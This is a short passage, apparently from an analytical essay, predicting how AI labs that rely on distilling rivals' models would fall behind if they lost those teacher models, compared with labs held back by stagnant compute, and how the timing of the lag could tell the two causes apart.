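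If the cheap models depend mainly on stronger ones, the lag should jump once and then level off, because a lab can lose the benefit of a teacher only once. Losing a threefold saving would add about 5 months to the lag. The labs that used rivals' outputs most should be affected most, even if they kept all their chips. They should struggle most in new fields, where they lack their own worked solutions, and should catch up again if a strong American model became easy to copy from.

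The difference in timing may be the most useful part of these predictions. Losing teacher models sets a lab back once, while stagnant compute puts it further behind every year. A few delayed releases in early 2027 won't distinguish the two, because stockpiled chips and unfinished projects will still affect the results. Models that labs start training after their stockpiles run low will be more informative, but they may not appear until late 2027 or later.
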